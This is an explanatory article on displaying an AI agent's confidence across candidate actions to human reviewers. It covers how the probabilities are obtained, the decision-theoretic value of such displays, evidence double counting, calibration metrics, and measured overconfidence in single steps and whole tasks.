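# Showing Human Reviewers an Agent's Confidence Across Its Options

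## What a confidence distribution is and what reviewers do with it

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions, often many in a row, such as settling a customer's complaint, editing a program or clicking through a website. A reviewer is a person who approves, rejects, corrects or rates what the agent chose. The reviewer's screen may show only the chosen action, or it may also show the probabilities the agent assigned to that action and its alternatives.

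Suppose a customer-service agent reads a complaint about a broken kettle and assigns a confidence of 0.48 to a refund, 0.42 to a replacement, 0.08 to escalation to a human colleague and 0.02 to refusing the claim. It proposes the refund, which a person must approve or reject. Whether that person judges better after seeing all four numbers than after seeing only the word "refund" depends partly on what the numbers measure, which varies considerably between systems.

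Each of the four actions is an option, and the four probabilities, which add up to 1, form a confidence distribution. The top probability is 0.48. The margin, the gap between the first and second probabilities, is 0.06. Entropy measures how spread out the whole set is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one option has all the probability and 2 bits when four options have a quarter each. In the kettle case it is 1.44 bits. These summaries can conflict. Suppose the agent had put 0.48 on the refund, 0.18 on the replacement and 0.17 on each of the others. The margin would grow to 0.30, which suggests a clearer preference, but the entropy would rise to 1.82 bits, which suggests more uncertainty. The top probability would still be 0.48, so a reviewer who saw only that number could not tell the two cases apart.

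Someone also has to choose the list of options, and that choice affects the numbers. Splitting the refund into "refund to card" at 0.30 and "store credit" at 0.18 moves the replacement to the top, even though the two refund options still total 0.48. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes the same problem in language models, where "heads" and "the coin landed on heads" each get part of the probability even though they mean the same thing.

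### Where the numbers come from

Many current agents run on a language model, which writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a phrase gives a probability for the phrase, but this is a poor way to compare actions. A longer phrase has more factors below 1, so it tends to score lower whatever its merit. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem for robots that follow spoken-style instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave". The language model first writes four candidate next steps. The program labels them A to D, adds E for "an option not listed here", asks the model which is right, and reads the probability of each letter. Every option is now one token long, and the letter probabilities serve as a distribution over actions.

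Models that write out their reasoning first complicate this. If the reasoning ends with "so a refund is best", the letter for the refund may follow with a probability near 1, however close the call was at the start. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, accordingly separate uncertainty about the answer before any particular line of reasoning from uncertainty once that reasoning is on the page. The second kind is not empty. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, scored 2,411 steps of an agent doing household chores in a text simulation, with GPT-5.2 judging which steps were right. Token probabilities over the text of the action ranked a right step as more certain than a wrong one about 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Over the text of the reasoning, the figure was between 60% and 68%, depending on the formula. (These are scores for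 one proposed action, not distributions over several.)

A more practical obstacle is that commercial providers have been withdrawing token probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what each interface returns. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Five is just enough to cover options labelled A to E, if no other token is among the top five. Google's Gemini stopped returning token probabilities with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude never returned them. Requesting them from another model, Astra, produces an error, according to *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026). Developers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can still get the probabilities of all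 tokens.

A developer without token probabilities can run the agent many times on the same case and count the outcomes. If 48 runs in 100 end in a refund, the refund gets 0.48. These shares approximate what the token probabilities would have given, but they are noisy, and close calls need many runs. If the true shares are 0.48 for a refund and 0.42 for a replacement, the replacement will come out ahead in about a quarter of 100-run batches. It takes roughly a thousand runs before the margin of 0.06 is twice its standard error. For an agent that takes many steps, the computation is multiplied by the number of steps. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) dismisses repeated sampling for interactive agents for this very reason.

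Counting also needs a rule for when two runs made the same choice. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, grouped screen clicks using a tolerance of 50 pixels. Most actions can't be compared by distance. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that two differently worded database queries can return the same result, while two identical calls to an outside service can return different results if conditions have changed between calls.

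Verbalised confidence is a probability that the model states in words or digits, either one figure for its answer or a figure for each option. It works on any model that produces text and needs only one run, so it is the most likely source of the figures on a reviewer's screen when the agent runs on a commercial model. The figures for the options may not add up to 1, so a program has to check them. They also change with the wording of the request. When Hsiao warned the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had been overconfident in the past and had it argue both sides first, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy at judging texts fell by more than half. Li and colleagues warn that asking for confidence alongside the reasoning may change the reasoning and lower accuracy.

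None of these sources seems to be best in general. Hsiao found that verbalised confidence was a steadier signal than token probabilities when recent GPT models acted as judges, contrary to older advice. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that stated confidence does better than agreement between runs when both get the same small number of runs. But *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the best source can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical. Kumar and colleagues compared methods for scoring single clicks and found that the methods' ranking on open-weight models barely predicted their ranking on three commercial ones (an average correlation of 0.08). Whoever builds the display therefore has to test the source on the agent in question.

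Game-playing agents get their numbers from an estimate of how good each move is. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, built agents for an enlarged tic-tac-toe with 36 squares. For every square, the agent's network estimates the chances of a win, a loss and a draw, and the square's score is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. These scores are not yet a confidence distribution, because they run from −1 to 1 and need not add up to any fixed total.

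### Likely to be chosen, or likely to be right

To pick a move, the agent converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function and then draws a move at random according to those probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of option $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the designer sets. Dividing the scores by a small $T$ widens the differences between them, so the best option gets nearly all of the confidence. A large $T$ brings the shares closer to equal. Suppose two moves score 0.5 and 0.4. Their shares are about 0.52 and 0.48 at temperature 1, but 0.73 and 0.27 at temperature 0.1, even though the agent's estimate of each move is the same.

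Dodge and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1. The temperature controlled how much the agent experimented during training, and they kept it above zero afterwards so that the same two agents would not play the same game every time. Neither reason had to do with informing readers, and their displays showed people the scores, not the probabilities. Language models use the same formula to turn their internal token scores into probabilities. If the kettle agent's 0.48 and 0.42 are softmax outputs at temperature 1, then at 0.1 they become 0.79 and 0.21, and the probabilities of escalation and refusal fall almost to zero. Changing only the temperature would make the agent look confident to a reviewer instead of torn between two options.

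Softmax gives a selection probability, which is how likely the agent is to choose an option. The reviewer of the refund wants a correctness probability, which is how likely the refund is to be the right thing to do. Wagner and Abend explain the difference with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and a predictor who gets credit for each correct guess. The predictor's best policy is to say "heads" every time, which makes the selection probability of heads 1 while its correctness probability is still 0.6. They argue that training a language model to give good answers pushes it towards the same policy, so its token probabilities should exceed its chance of being right. They also argue that much of what researchers report as overconfidence is therefore a category error. Counting the agent's choices over repeated runs does not help, since it estimates the same selection probability. Verbalised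 confidence is at least meant to estimate the correctness probability, though Wagner and Abend concede that models often estimate it badly.

This account of what the numbers mean is persuasive, but in practice the two quantities can still be close. Lin and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that, given suitable prompts, large models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions roughly matched how often the answers were right. The builders of a particular agent have to check its numbers against outcomes to find out whether they match too.

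Selection probabilities add up to 1 because the agent takes one action, but correctness probabilities do so only if exactly one option is right. If the shop's policy allows either a refund or a replacement for a broken kettle, each might have a 90% chance of being acceptable, and displaying selection probabilities of 0.48 and 0.42 would make two good options look doubtful.

An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the cases it gives 70% turn out right. Calibration alone does not make the probabilities useful. An agent that gave every case its average success rate would be calibrated, but the numbers would not help its reviewer decide which cases to check.

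### What the reviewer has to do

The kettle reviewer approves or rejects before the agent acts. The chance that the refund is right bears most directly on that decision, and the 0.42 matters mainly because it points to an alternative worth considering.

Ren and colleagues instead ask the person to choose from a list of options called a prediction set. Their program includes every option whose probability exceeds a threshold, which it sets from earlier cases so that the set contains the right option with a chosen frequency. If the set has one option, the robot acts. If it has several, the person picks one, supplies the missing action when the answer is E, or halts the robot. The method has a mathematical guarantee on how often the robot completes its task, but the guarantee assumes that the person always chooses correctly, which a study of reviewers would need to test.

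Other reviewers work after the agent has finished. An auditor reads a trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's steps on one task, to find the step where it went wrong. A rater judges the agent as a whole. The ten participants in the study by Dodge and colleagues did some of both. They stepped through games move by move, with charts of how the agent had scored every square, then rated the players and finally ranked six agents from best to worst. Two participants got the whole order right. Seven placed the best agent correctly and seven the worst, but only three correctly placed the third-best agent and only three the fourth-best. Because every participant had the scores, the study cannot show whether the scores helped.

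Reviewers can do better by being more accurate, catching a larger share of the agent's errors, or spending less time and effort. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the reviewer's verdict is right. If the reviewer chooses among options, the action that replaces a bad one must also be right. A display that takes a minute to read has to improve review enough to justify the time. Over-reliance is accepting the agent's choice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right.

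Accuracy alone can hide both. Suppose the agent is right in 80 cases out of 100. A reviewer who approves everything gives 80 correct verdicts, catches no errors and spends almost no time. A second reviewer rejects 15 of the 20 wrong choices and also 15 of the 80 right ones. This reviewer also gives 80 correct verdicts, but catches three quarters of the errors and does much more work. Which reviewer does better depends on how harmful a wrong refund is compared with a needless rejection.

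## Theory: when the numbers could change a reviewer's decision

The kettle shop needs to assign costs to wrong refunds and checks before it can compare them. Suppose a full check, in which the reviewer reads the order history and phones the customer, costs 20 and always reveals the right action. Approving the refund without a check costs nothing if the refund is right, 10 if the right action is a replacement, 30 if it is escalation and 100 if it is refusal. Assume for now that exactly one action is right and that the agent's numbers are calibrated probabilities that each action is right.

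The expected loss from approving is the cost of each kind of mistake times its probability, added up. For the agent's 0.48, 0.42, 0.08 and 0.02 it is

$$0.42 \times 10 + 0.08 \times 30 + 0.02 \times 100 = 8.6$$

This is less than 20, so the reviewer should approve, even though the refund is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Now suppose the next complaint gets 0.48, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.30:

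$$0.10 \times 10 + 0.12 \times 30 + 0.30 \times 100 = 34.6$$

This time the reviewer should check. The top probability is 0.48 in both cases, so the reviewer cannot use it to decide. The margin is misleading, because it is wider in the case that needs checking (0.18 against 0.06).

The top probability would be enough if every kind of wrong refund cost the same. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) solve this simpler problem for answers from a language model. A cheap score estimates the chance that an answer is correct, and the system can accept the answer, reject it or request a reliable check, such as inspection by a person. If the score is calibrated, the cheapest policy is to accept answers that score above one threshold, reject those below a second, lower threshold and check those in between. The system needs the fewest checks when scores are near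 0 or 1. In the kettle shop, no threshold on the top probability can determine which claims to check, because a wrongly paid claim costs ten times as much as a refund that should have been a replacement.

The right decision also depends on the stakes, even when the probabilities stay the same. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. The agent should use the address unchecked to send routine documents, but confirm it before sending something valuable. If the check is unreliable, the agent should decline without checking once the potential harm is high enough, because even a reassuring result would leave too much risk.

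### What the display is worth

In decision theory, the value of a signal is the expected gain from making the best decision with it rather than the best decision without it. To compute this, we also need to know how often each kind of display comes up at the shop. Suppose 80% of proposed refunds come with the first distribution and 20% with the second. A reviewer who knows this but sees only the word "refund" faces an average loss of 0.8 × 8.6 + 0.2 × 34.6 = 13.8 from approving. That is below the loss of 20 from checking, so the best policy without the display is to approve everything. With the display, the reviewer approves the first kind and checks the second, for an average loss of 0.8 × 8.6 + 0.2 × 20 = 10.88. The display therefore reduces the average loss by 2.92 per case, and it is worth reading only if the time and effort of reading it amount to less than that.

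Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, write the general definition as

$$IV(V) = R(V) - R(\emptyset)$$

Here $R(V)$ is the expected payoff of someone who knows how the signal $V$ relates to outcomes and picks the best action for each value. $R(\emptyset)$ is the payoff of the best single action for all cases. In the shop these are −10.88 and −13.8.

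The whole gain comes from the fifth of cases in which the display changes the decision. Averaged over everything the reviewer might see, the expected loss from approving is still 13.8, so the display does not make the refunds themselves safer. Wang and colleagues prove this in general and conclude that a check has no value unless its result could change what the agent does.

The display's value depends heavily on the mix of cases. If only 1% of refunds came with the second distribution, the display would be worth about 0.15. At 50%, a reviewer without the display would check everything at a cost of 20, and the display would be worth 5.7 because it would now save needless checks. The value peaks at about 44%, where a reviewer without the display would be indifferent between approving and checking.

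A display of the top probability alone is worth nothing in this shop. A red or green flag computed from the expected loss would be worth the full 2.92 and take less time to read, and so would a bare list of the options above 0.25. A program could also apply the rule and send only the second kind of case to a person. So if the costs are known and the reviewer has nothing else to add, the numbers are useful, but there is little reason for a person to read them.

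### What counts as misusing the display

Experimenters can compare real reviewers' payoffs with the ideal reviewer's. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calls the ideal reviewer's payoff the rational agent benchmark, and calls the payoff without the signal the baseline. Nobody restricted to the same information can beat the benchmark on average. A group of kettle reviewers who averaged a loss of 12.3 would have gained about half of the display's possible benefit, while a group who averaged 15 would have done better to ignore the display.

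Counting cases of over-reliance gives a different answer. The ideal reviewer approves every refund with the first distribution, even though 52% of those refunds are wrong. If a study scored each wrong approval as over-reliance, it would count the best possible use of the display as a failure more than half the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) applies the benchmark to people who choose between their own answer and an AI's. It separates two kinds of loss: one from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and one from failing to tell which cases the AI handles better than they do.

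A benchmark exists only if the experiment defines one. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, list what participants need to know: the possible states of the world, the actions they can take, how the experimenters will score each action in each state, and enough about how the signal relates to the state to calculate the probability of each state. If any of these is missing, participants have to guess what problem they are solving, and a decision scored as wrong may be a good answer to the problem they guessed.

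Their example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants see a prediction of whether each flight will be late, along with "the model's confidence in its prediction". They lose money if they book a late flight or pass up a punctual one. But the researchers don't tell them how often flights are late or specify which facts the confidence score takes into account. Even a perfectly rational participant could not convert the score into a probability of delay, so the researchers have no grounds for calling anyone's bookings biased. An agent-review study would have the same problem if it showed reviewers 0.48 without telling them whether that was a selection probability or a correctness probability.

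Hullman and colleagues checked 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. The framework applied to 39, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to find the best decision in at least one condition. In 25 of the 39, the researchers scored decisions by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants. The version published in 2025 has a new title, *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*.

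When a study defines the problem, researchers can investigate where the loss arises. A reviewer of kettle claims might start with the wrong idea of how often claims deserve refusal, misread 0.30 as 0.03, read it correctly but adjust their beliefs too little, or form the right beliefs and approve anyway. These errors would need different remedies, such as training for the first and a clearer layout for the second.

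Hullman and colleagues address the objection that real reviewers know a lot about their work that no instruction sheet contains. They reply that researchers who rely on this knowledge are partly grading participants on whether their private beliefs match the researchers' own. They suggest recording each person's judgment before showing the AI's and treating it as part of the available information. They also accept that a randomised experiment with an underspecified task can show that a display raised accuracy, though it can't show that people used the display badly.

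### Adding the reviewer's own evidence

A person's own evidence about a case is what an automatic rule lacks. The simplest way to combine it with the agent's is in odds. Take a choice between actions A and B, with no reason beforehand to favour either. The agent displays 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B, which is 4 to 1 for A. The reviewer has separate evidence that favours B by 2 to 1. The odds multiply:

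$$\frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{1}$$

The resulting odds are 2 to 1 for A, or a probability of 67%. The reviewer should still prefer A, though less confidently than the agent. If the agent had displayed 0.60 and 0.40, the same evidence would have shifted the odds to 4 to 3 for B. A reviewer who saw only "A" could not tell these two cases apart.

As Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show, multiplying is correct only under certain conditions. Both sets of odds must be calibrated and start from the same prior, meaning the odds before anyone looks at the particular case. The two bodies of evidence must also be independent once the right answer is fixed. If the prior is not even, both sets of odds already contain it, and the reviewer has to divide it out once. Suppose A is right three times as often as B in general, and that the agent's 4 to 1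 for A and the reviewer's 2 to 1 for B both take this into account. The product is again 2 to 1 for A, but dividing by 3 leaves 3 to 2 for B. (If the reviewer's 2 to 1 describes only the new evidence, as in the first example, there is nothing to divide out.)

The same method works with more options, and here the small probabilities matter. Suppose the kettle reviewer notices a photo that the agent never saw. Such a photo is ten times as likely if the claim should be refused as it is if any other action is right. The reviewer multiplies the agent's 0.02 for refusal by ten and rescales the four probabilities to sum to 1. Refusal rises to 17%, and the expected loss from approving rises from 8.6 to 22.5, so the reviewer should now check. If the screen showed only the top probability, the reviewer would not know whether the photo had raised the chance of refusal from 2% or from 30%.

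This calculation can be wrong even if the agent is calibrated over all cases, because its 0.02 could be too low among cases with suspicious photos. Human-aligned calibration is one attempt to deal with this kind of problem.

### When both have read the same complaint

Independence is the condition reviewers are most likely to break. Suppose the agent and the reviewer read the same complaint, know nothing else, and each arrive at 4 to 1 for A. A reviewer who multiplies the two odds gets 16 to 1, or 94%. But the complaint is only one piece of evidence, so the correct odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%. If a wrong A costs 150 and a check costs 20, the expected loss from approving is 30, so the reviewer should check. A reviewer who double counts the complaint calculates an expected loss of 8.8 and approves.

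Most cases will lie somewhere in between. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, define the overlap $\lambda$ as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. For two equally strong sources and an even prior, the correct combination of the odds $o_A$ and $o_H$ is

$$\log o = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,(\log o_A + \log o_H)$$

Two reports that each give odds of 4 to 1 combine to 16 to 1 if they share no evidence, about 6.3 to 1 if they share half their evidence, and 4 to 1 if they share all of it.

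In this example, double counting changes how sure the reviewer is but never which action looks better. Tammet and colleagues prove the related result that averaging two probabilities, multiplying their odds and taking the geometric mean of their odds always favour the same side of 50%. An experiment in which people only pick the likelier answer can therefore miss the error completely, while one in which they decide whether to pay for a check would reveal it.

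When the sources differ in strength, double counting can also lead a person to pick the wrong option. In Kong and colleagues' model, a person who gives the AI full weight and ignores an overlap of 0.9 becomes less accurate with the AI's advice unless its evidence is at least 80% as strong as the person's own. The loss is modest, at most about one percentage point by the model's formula for someone who is right 76% of the time alone. People who discount the AI are partly protected because they give less weight to the evidence they count twice.

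Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for these errors in 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against a panel of five specialists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average. Diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its probabilities as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same image. Only the second error can do harm. Agarwal and colleagues show that the AI's probabilities would still help if radiologists merely gave them too little weight.

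Overlap may be smaller elsewhere. Kong and colleagues analysed data from workers who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with help from one of two older chatbots. They estimated an overlap of 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, with more overlap in mathematics than in physics or moral reasoning. The larger problem was that workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. An agent's reviewer is probably more like the radiologists than like these workers, and a reviewer who reads only the agent's log has hardly any independent evidence to add.

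### When even an ideal reviewer gains nothing

An ideal reviewer can ignore the display, so it cannot make their decision worse, though reading it takes time. For real reviewers, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the gain as the value the AI's information would add to the person's own if used perfectly, minus a penalty for using it imperfectly. If the AI's information would add nothing even when used perfectly, neither training nor a better layout can make the display useful.

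Showing the numbers has no value when the reviewer knows nothing that the agent doesn't and has no way to check. Without the order history and the telephone, a reviewer can only agree if the agent has already proposed the action with the lowest expected loss, whatever the numbers are. The relevant knowledge includes knowing the costs. An agent that always proposes the most likely action would propose a refund for the second complaint, at an expected loss of 34.6. If passing any case to a colleague cost a flat 15, a reviewer who knew that could use the numbers to choose a better action. Being able to check is also enough by itself to make the numbers useful, since the reviewer who gained 2.92 per case had no private evidence.

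The display is also worthless if nothing it could show would change the reviewer's action. If the shop sold cheaper goods and every loss were half as large, the two complaints would have expected losses of 4.3 and 17.3, and the reviewer should approve both. If the losses were three times as large, the expected losses would be 25.8 and 103.8, and the reviewer should check both. The probabilities are equally accurate in each case, but they help only if the losses are between about 0.58 and 2.3 times their original size. A company rule that every refund needs a full check would also make the display worthless. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) makes the general point that a signal can change someone's beliefs and still have no value for a particular decision.

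Whether anything would change the action does depend on what else the reviewer has. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. After one flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. After two independent flags it is 83.1%. Either source might look useless on its own and still be decisive alongside the other. (If both flags came from the same blurred spot on the same scan, the chance would stay near 6.5%.)

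Finally, the numbers may be selection probabilities with no relation to correctness. Suppose the two distributions only reflect the agent's habits, and refunds turn out wrong in the same ways and equally often under both. Approving then has an expected loss of 13.8 whichever distribution is shown, and the ideal reviewer ignores the display and approves. A reviewer who reads the numbers as probabilities of being correct needlessly checks a fifth of the cases, which raises the average loss to 15.04.

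Miscalibrated numbers can still help a reviewer who has seen the agent's record. If the agent is right in 80% of the cases it gives 0.99 and 50% of those it gives 0.90, the reviewer can read the numbers as 80% and 50% and still tell which cases are more likely to be right. A reviewer who hasn't seen the record and takes 0.99 at face value will underestimate the risk. If a wrong action costs 150, the expected loss from approving looks like 1.5 when it is really 30, so the reviewer skips a check that was worth paying for.

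## Measurements: whether agents' probabilities match what happens

To know how far to trust an agent's 0.99, a reviewer needs a record of the probabilities the agent gave in past cases and of what turned out to be right. There are several ways to score such a record, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's stated probabilities with its results. In August 2026, the researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks, using web search, computing tools and copies of itself in parallel. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures because they were already solved or badly stated. For the other 87,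 the stated probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but the model found nine.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated probability | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

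$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in band $b$, $N$ is the total number of cases, $\bar p_b$ is the mean stated probability in the band, and $\bar y_b$ is the share of cases in the band that succeeded. The gap in the first band is 0.477, and the ECE over all five bands is 0.513. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE close to 0.

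The Brier score does without bands. For each case it takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and squares it, and the score is the average of these squares. Lower is better. The model scored 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. For several options, the squares are added up over the whole list:

$$B = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

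The outcome $y_i$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a single case can score anything from 0 to 2. The kettle agent's probabilities of 0.48, 0.42, 0.08 and 0.02 would score 0.45 if the refund was right and 1.37 if refusal was. An agent gets its best average score by reporting the true probabilities.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUROC was 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 0.75 or more (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). These figures are rough because there were only nine successes, especially as some of the solved problems shared an argument.

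So the numbers were very poor as probabilities but fairly useful as a ranking. A forecast of 0.103 for every conjecture would have been perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking, with an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.5. A reviewer who has time to check ten cases in a hundred mainly needs good ranking. A reviewer deciding whether one refund is worth a check that costs 20 needs calibration, because the expected loss is calculated from the probabilities. Calibration is also much easier to repair. Anyone with the table above can read the model's 0.8 as something nearer 0.4, but that kind of relabelling can't improve the ranking.

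In ECE, overconfident and underconfident cases in the same band cancel out, and the result depends on where the researcher draws the bands. In a small sample, even a perfectly calibrated agent will usually have an ECE above 0 by chance.

### Why the runners-up need testing too

Suppose an agent handles 100 claims and shows the same probabilities for each: 0.6 for a refund, 0.3 for a replacement and 0.1 for refusal. The refund turns out to be right 60 times, the replacement 10 times and refusal 30 times. The top probability matches how often the refund was right, so its ECE is 0. But the agent ranks replacement above refusal, even though refusal was right three times as often.

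With the shop's costs from earlier, the displayed probabilities give an expected loss from approving of 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 13. That is less than the 20 for a check, so the reviewer approves. The actual average loss is 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 31, so the reviewer should have checked every claim. A Brier score for the top probability alone would not reveal the problem, because it is 0.24 whichever order the two smaller probabilities are in. The Brier score over all three options would reveal it, since it averages 0.62 here and would average 0.54 if the agent had swapped those two probabilities.

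The agent in this example has top-label calibration but not full calibration. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) formally defines full calibration as requiring that, among all cases with the same set of probabilities, each option is right at the rate given by its probability. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), top-label calibration is the most common type, and the difference could matter for safety when an unlikely outcome would have severe consequences. Mistaking a refusal for a refund is a minor example.

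Some tests fall in between. One checks each option's probability separately, but errors can still cancel. A replacement shown at 0.42 might be right 52% of the time when a refund is the top option and 32% of the time when escalation is, which averages to 42% if the two cases are equally common. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes checking the top probability separately for each top option, because an agent could be too sure of its refunds and not sure enough of its replacements. The choice of test can also change which correction method performs better. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) cites comparisons in which one way of correcting a classifier did better than another on the top label but worse on the individual classes.

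Full calibration is rarely tested because it takes so many cases. If an agent rounds to the nearest 0.1, a single probability can take 11 values, but a distribution over four options can take 286 forms, and one over five options can take 1,001. Collecting 100 cases for each of the 286 forms would require 28,600 kettle claims with known right answers. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* describes full calibration as infeasible to achieve or verify with even four or five classes, and *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of cases needed to test it grows exponentially with the number of options. The shop could run a narrower test that compares the expected loss each display implies with the losses that followed. In the example, the difference between 13 and 31 would reveal the problem within a few dozen claims.

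### From single steps to whole tasks

An agent that takes many steps can state a probability for each step or for the whole task. It has step-level calibration if 98% of the steps it rates at 98% are right, and someone who approves a single action needs this kind. It has trajectory-level calibration if 67% of the tasks it rates at 67% succeed, which is what someone needs when deciding whether to let the agent carry on.

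It is tempting to get from one to the other by multiplying. Twenty steps at 0.98 each give

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

This is correct if the steps succeed or fail independently and if a single error ruins the task. Agents often break both conditions.

If errors are not independent, a success rate of 0.98 per step over twenty steps is compatible with a task success rate anywhere from 0.60 to 0.98, even before we consider recovery. The task rate is highest when errors cluster in the same few trajectories, as they would if they all came from misreading the original complaint. At the extreme, 2% of trajectories go wrong at every step and the other 98% are free of errors. The task rate is lowest when no trajectory contains more than one error, because 40% of trajectories then contain one and only 60% are clean. The agent may also recover from some errors. It can close a wrong file after opening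 it, for example, though an email to the wrong customer is harder to undo. If the agent repairs half of its mistakes, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and the success rate for twenty independent steps rises to 0.82.

Lin and colleagues ran an agent based on the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B through 512 episodes of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with up to 50 steps per episode. They counted a step as right if it did not increase the remaining distance to the goal, as calculated by a planning program. Multiplying the steps' success rates predicted that the agent would get through 20 steps without a mistake 49% of the time, but it did so 62% of the time. For 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the real figure was 27%. The predictions were too low because errors clustered, as they would if one mistake led to the next.

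In episodes where the agent took a wrong step, it later returned to its earlier distance from the goal 60% of the time but completed the task only 10% of the time. Its stated confidence in the first wrong action averaged 0.86, so an auditor scanning the log for low numbers would probably have missed the error.

At every step the agent also stated its chance of completing the task. These forecasts averaged 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten, while its confidence in the individual steps was too low throughout. Successful episodes tend to finish early, so an episode still running at step 45 will probably fail, but the forecasts did not fall enough to reflect this. A simple formula that used only the step number ranked successes above failures much better than the agent did (an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53). With Llama-3.1-8B, another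 small model, the agent's AUROC was 0.29, meaning it usually ranked failures above successes.

The drift also appears in larger models. When Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 300 multi-step research questions, it got 72% of them right, but its forecasts were too high at every step, by 25 points early on and by 61 points late (though the late figure is based on only 13 forecasts). A single calibration score for a whole run can hide this pattern. In an earlier run with Qwen2.5-32B, recalibrating on all steps together reduced the overall error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

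### How far off frontier agents are

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested agents from six leading companies on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, asking each question three times. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence at 90 or more out of 100 for all 123 answers. Its average confidence was 98.5, while 83% of the answers were right. Because the scores were all so high, they would have been little help to a reviewer deciding which answers to check.

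Anthropic's Fable 5 did better. When it stated a confidence of 90 or more, its average confidence was 94.5 and it was right 95% of the time. When Sánchez mixed the relevant documents in with irrelevant ones, its average confidence for these answers was 93.5 and it was right 89% of the time. In both conditions, only about 65% of its answers with a confidence in the 80s were right. It would have been sensible for a reviewer to check every answer below 90, though the groups are small (20 answers in the 80s in one condition and 26 in the other).

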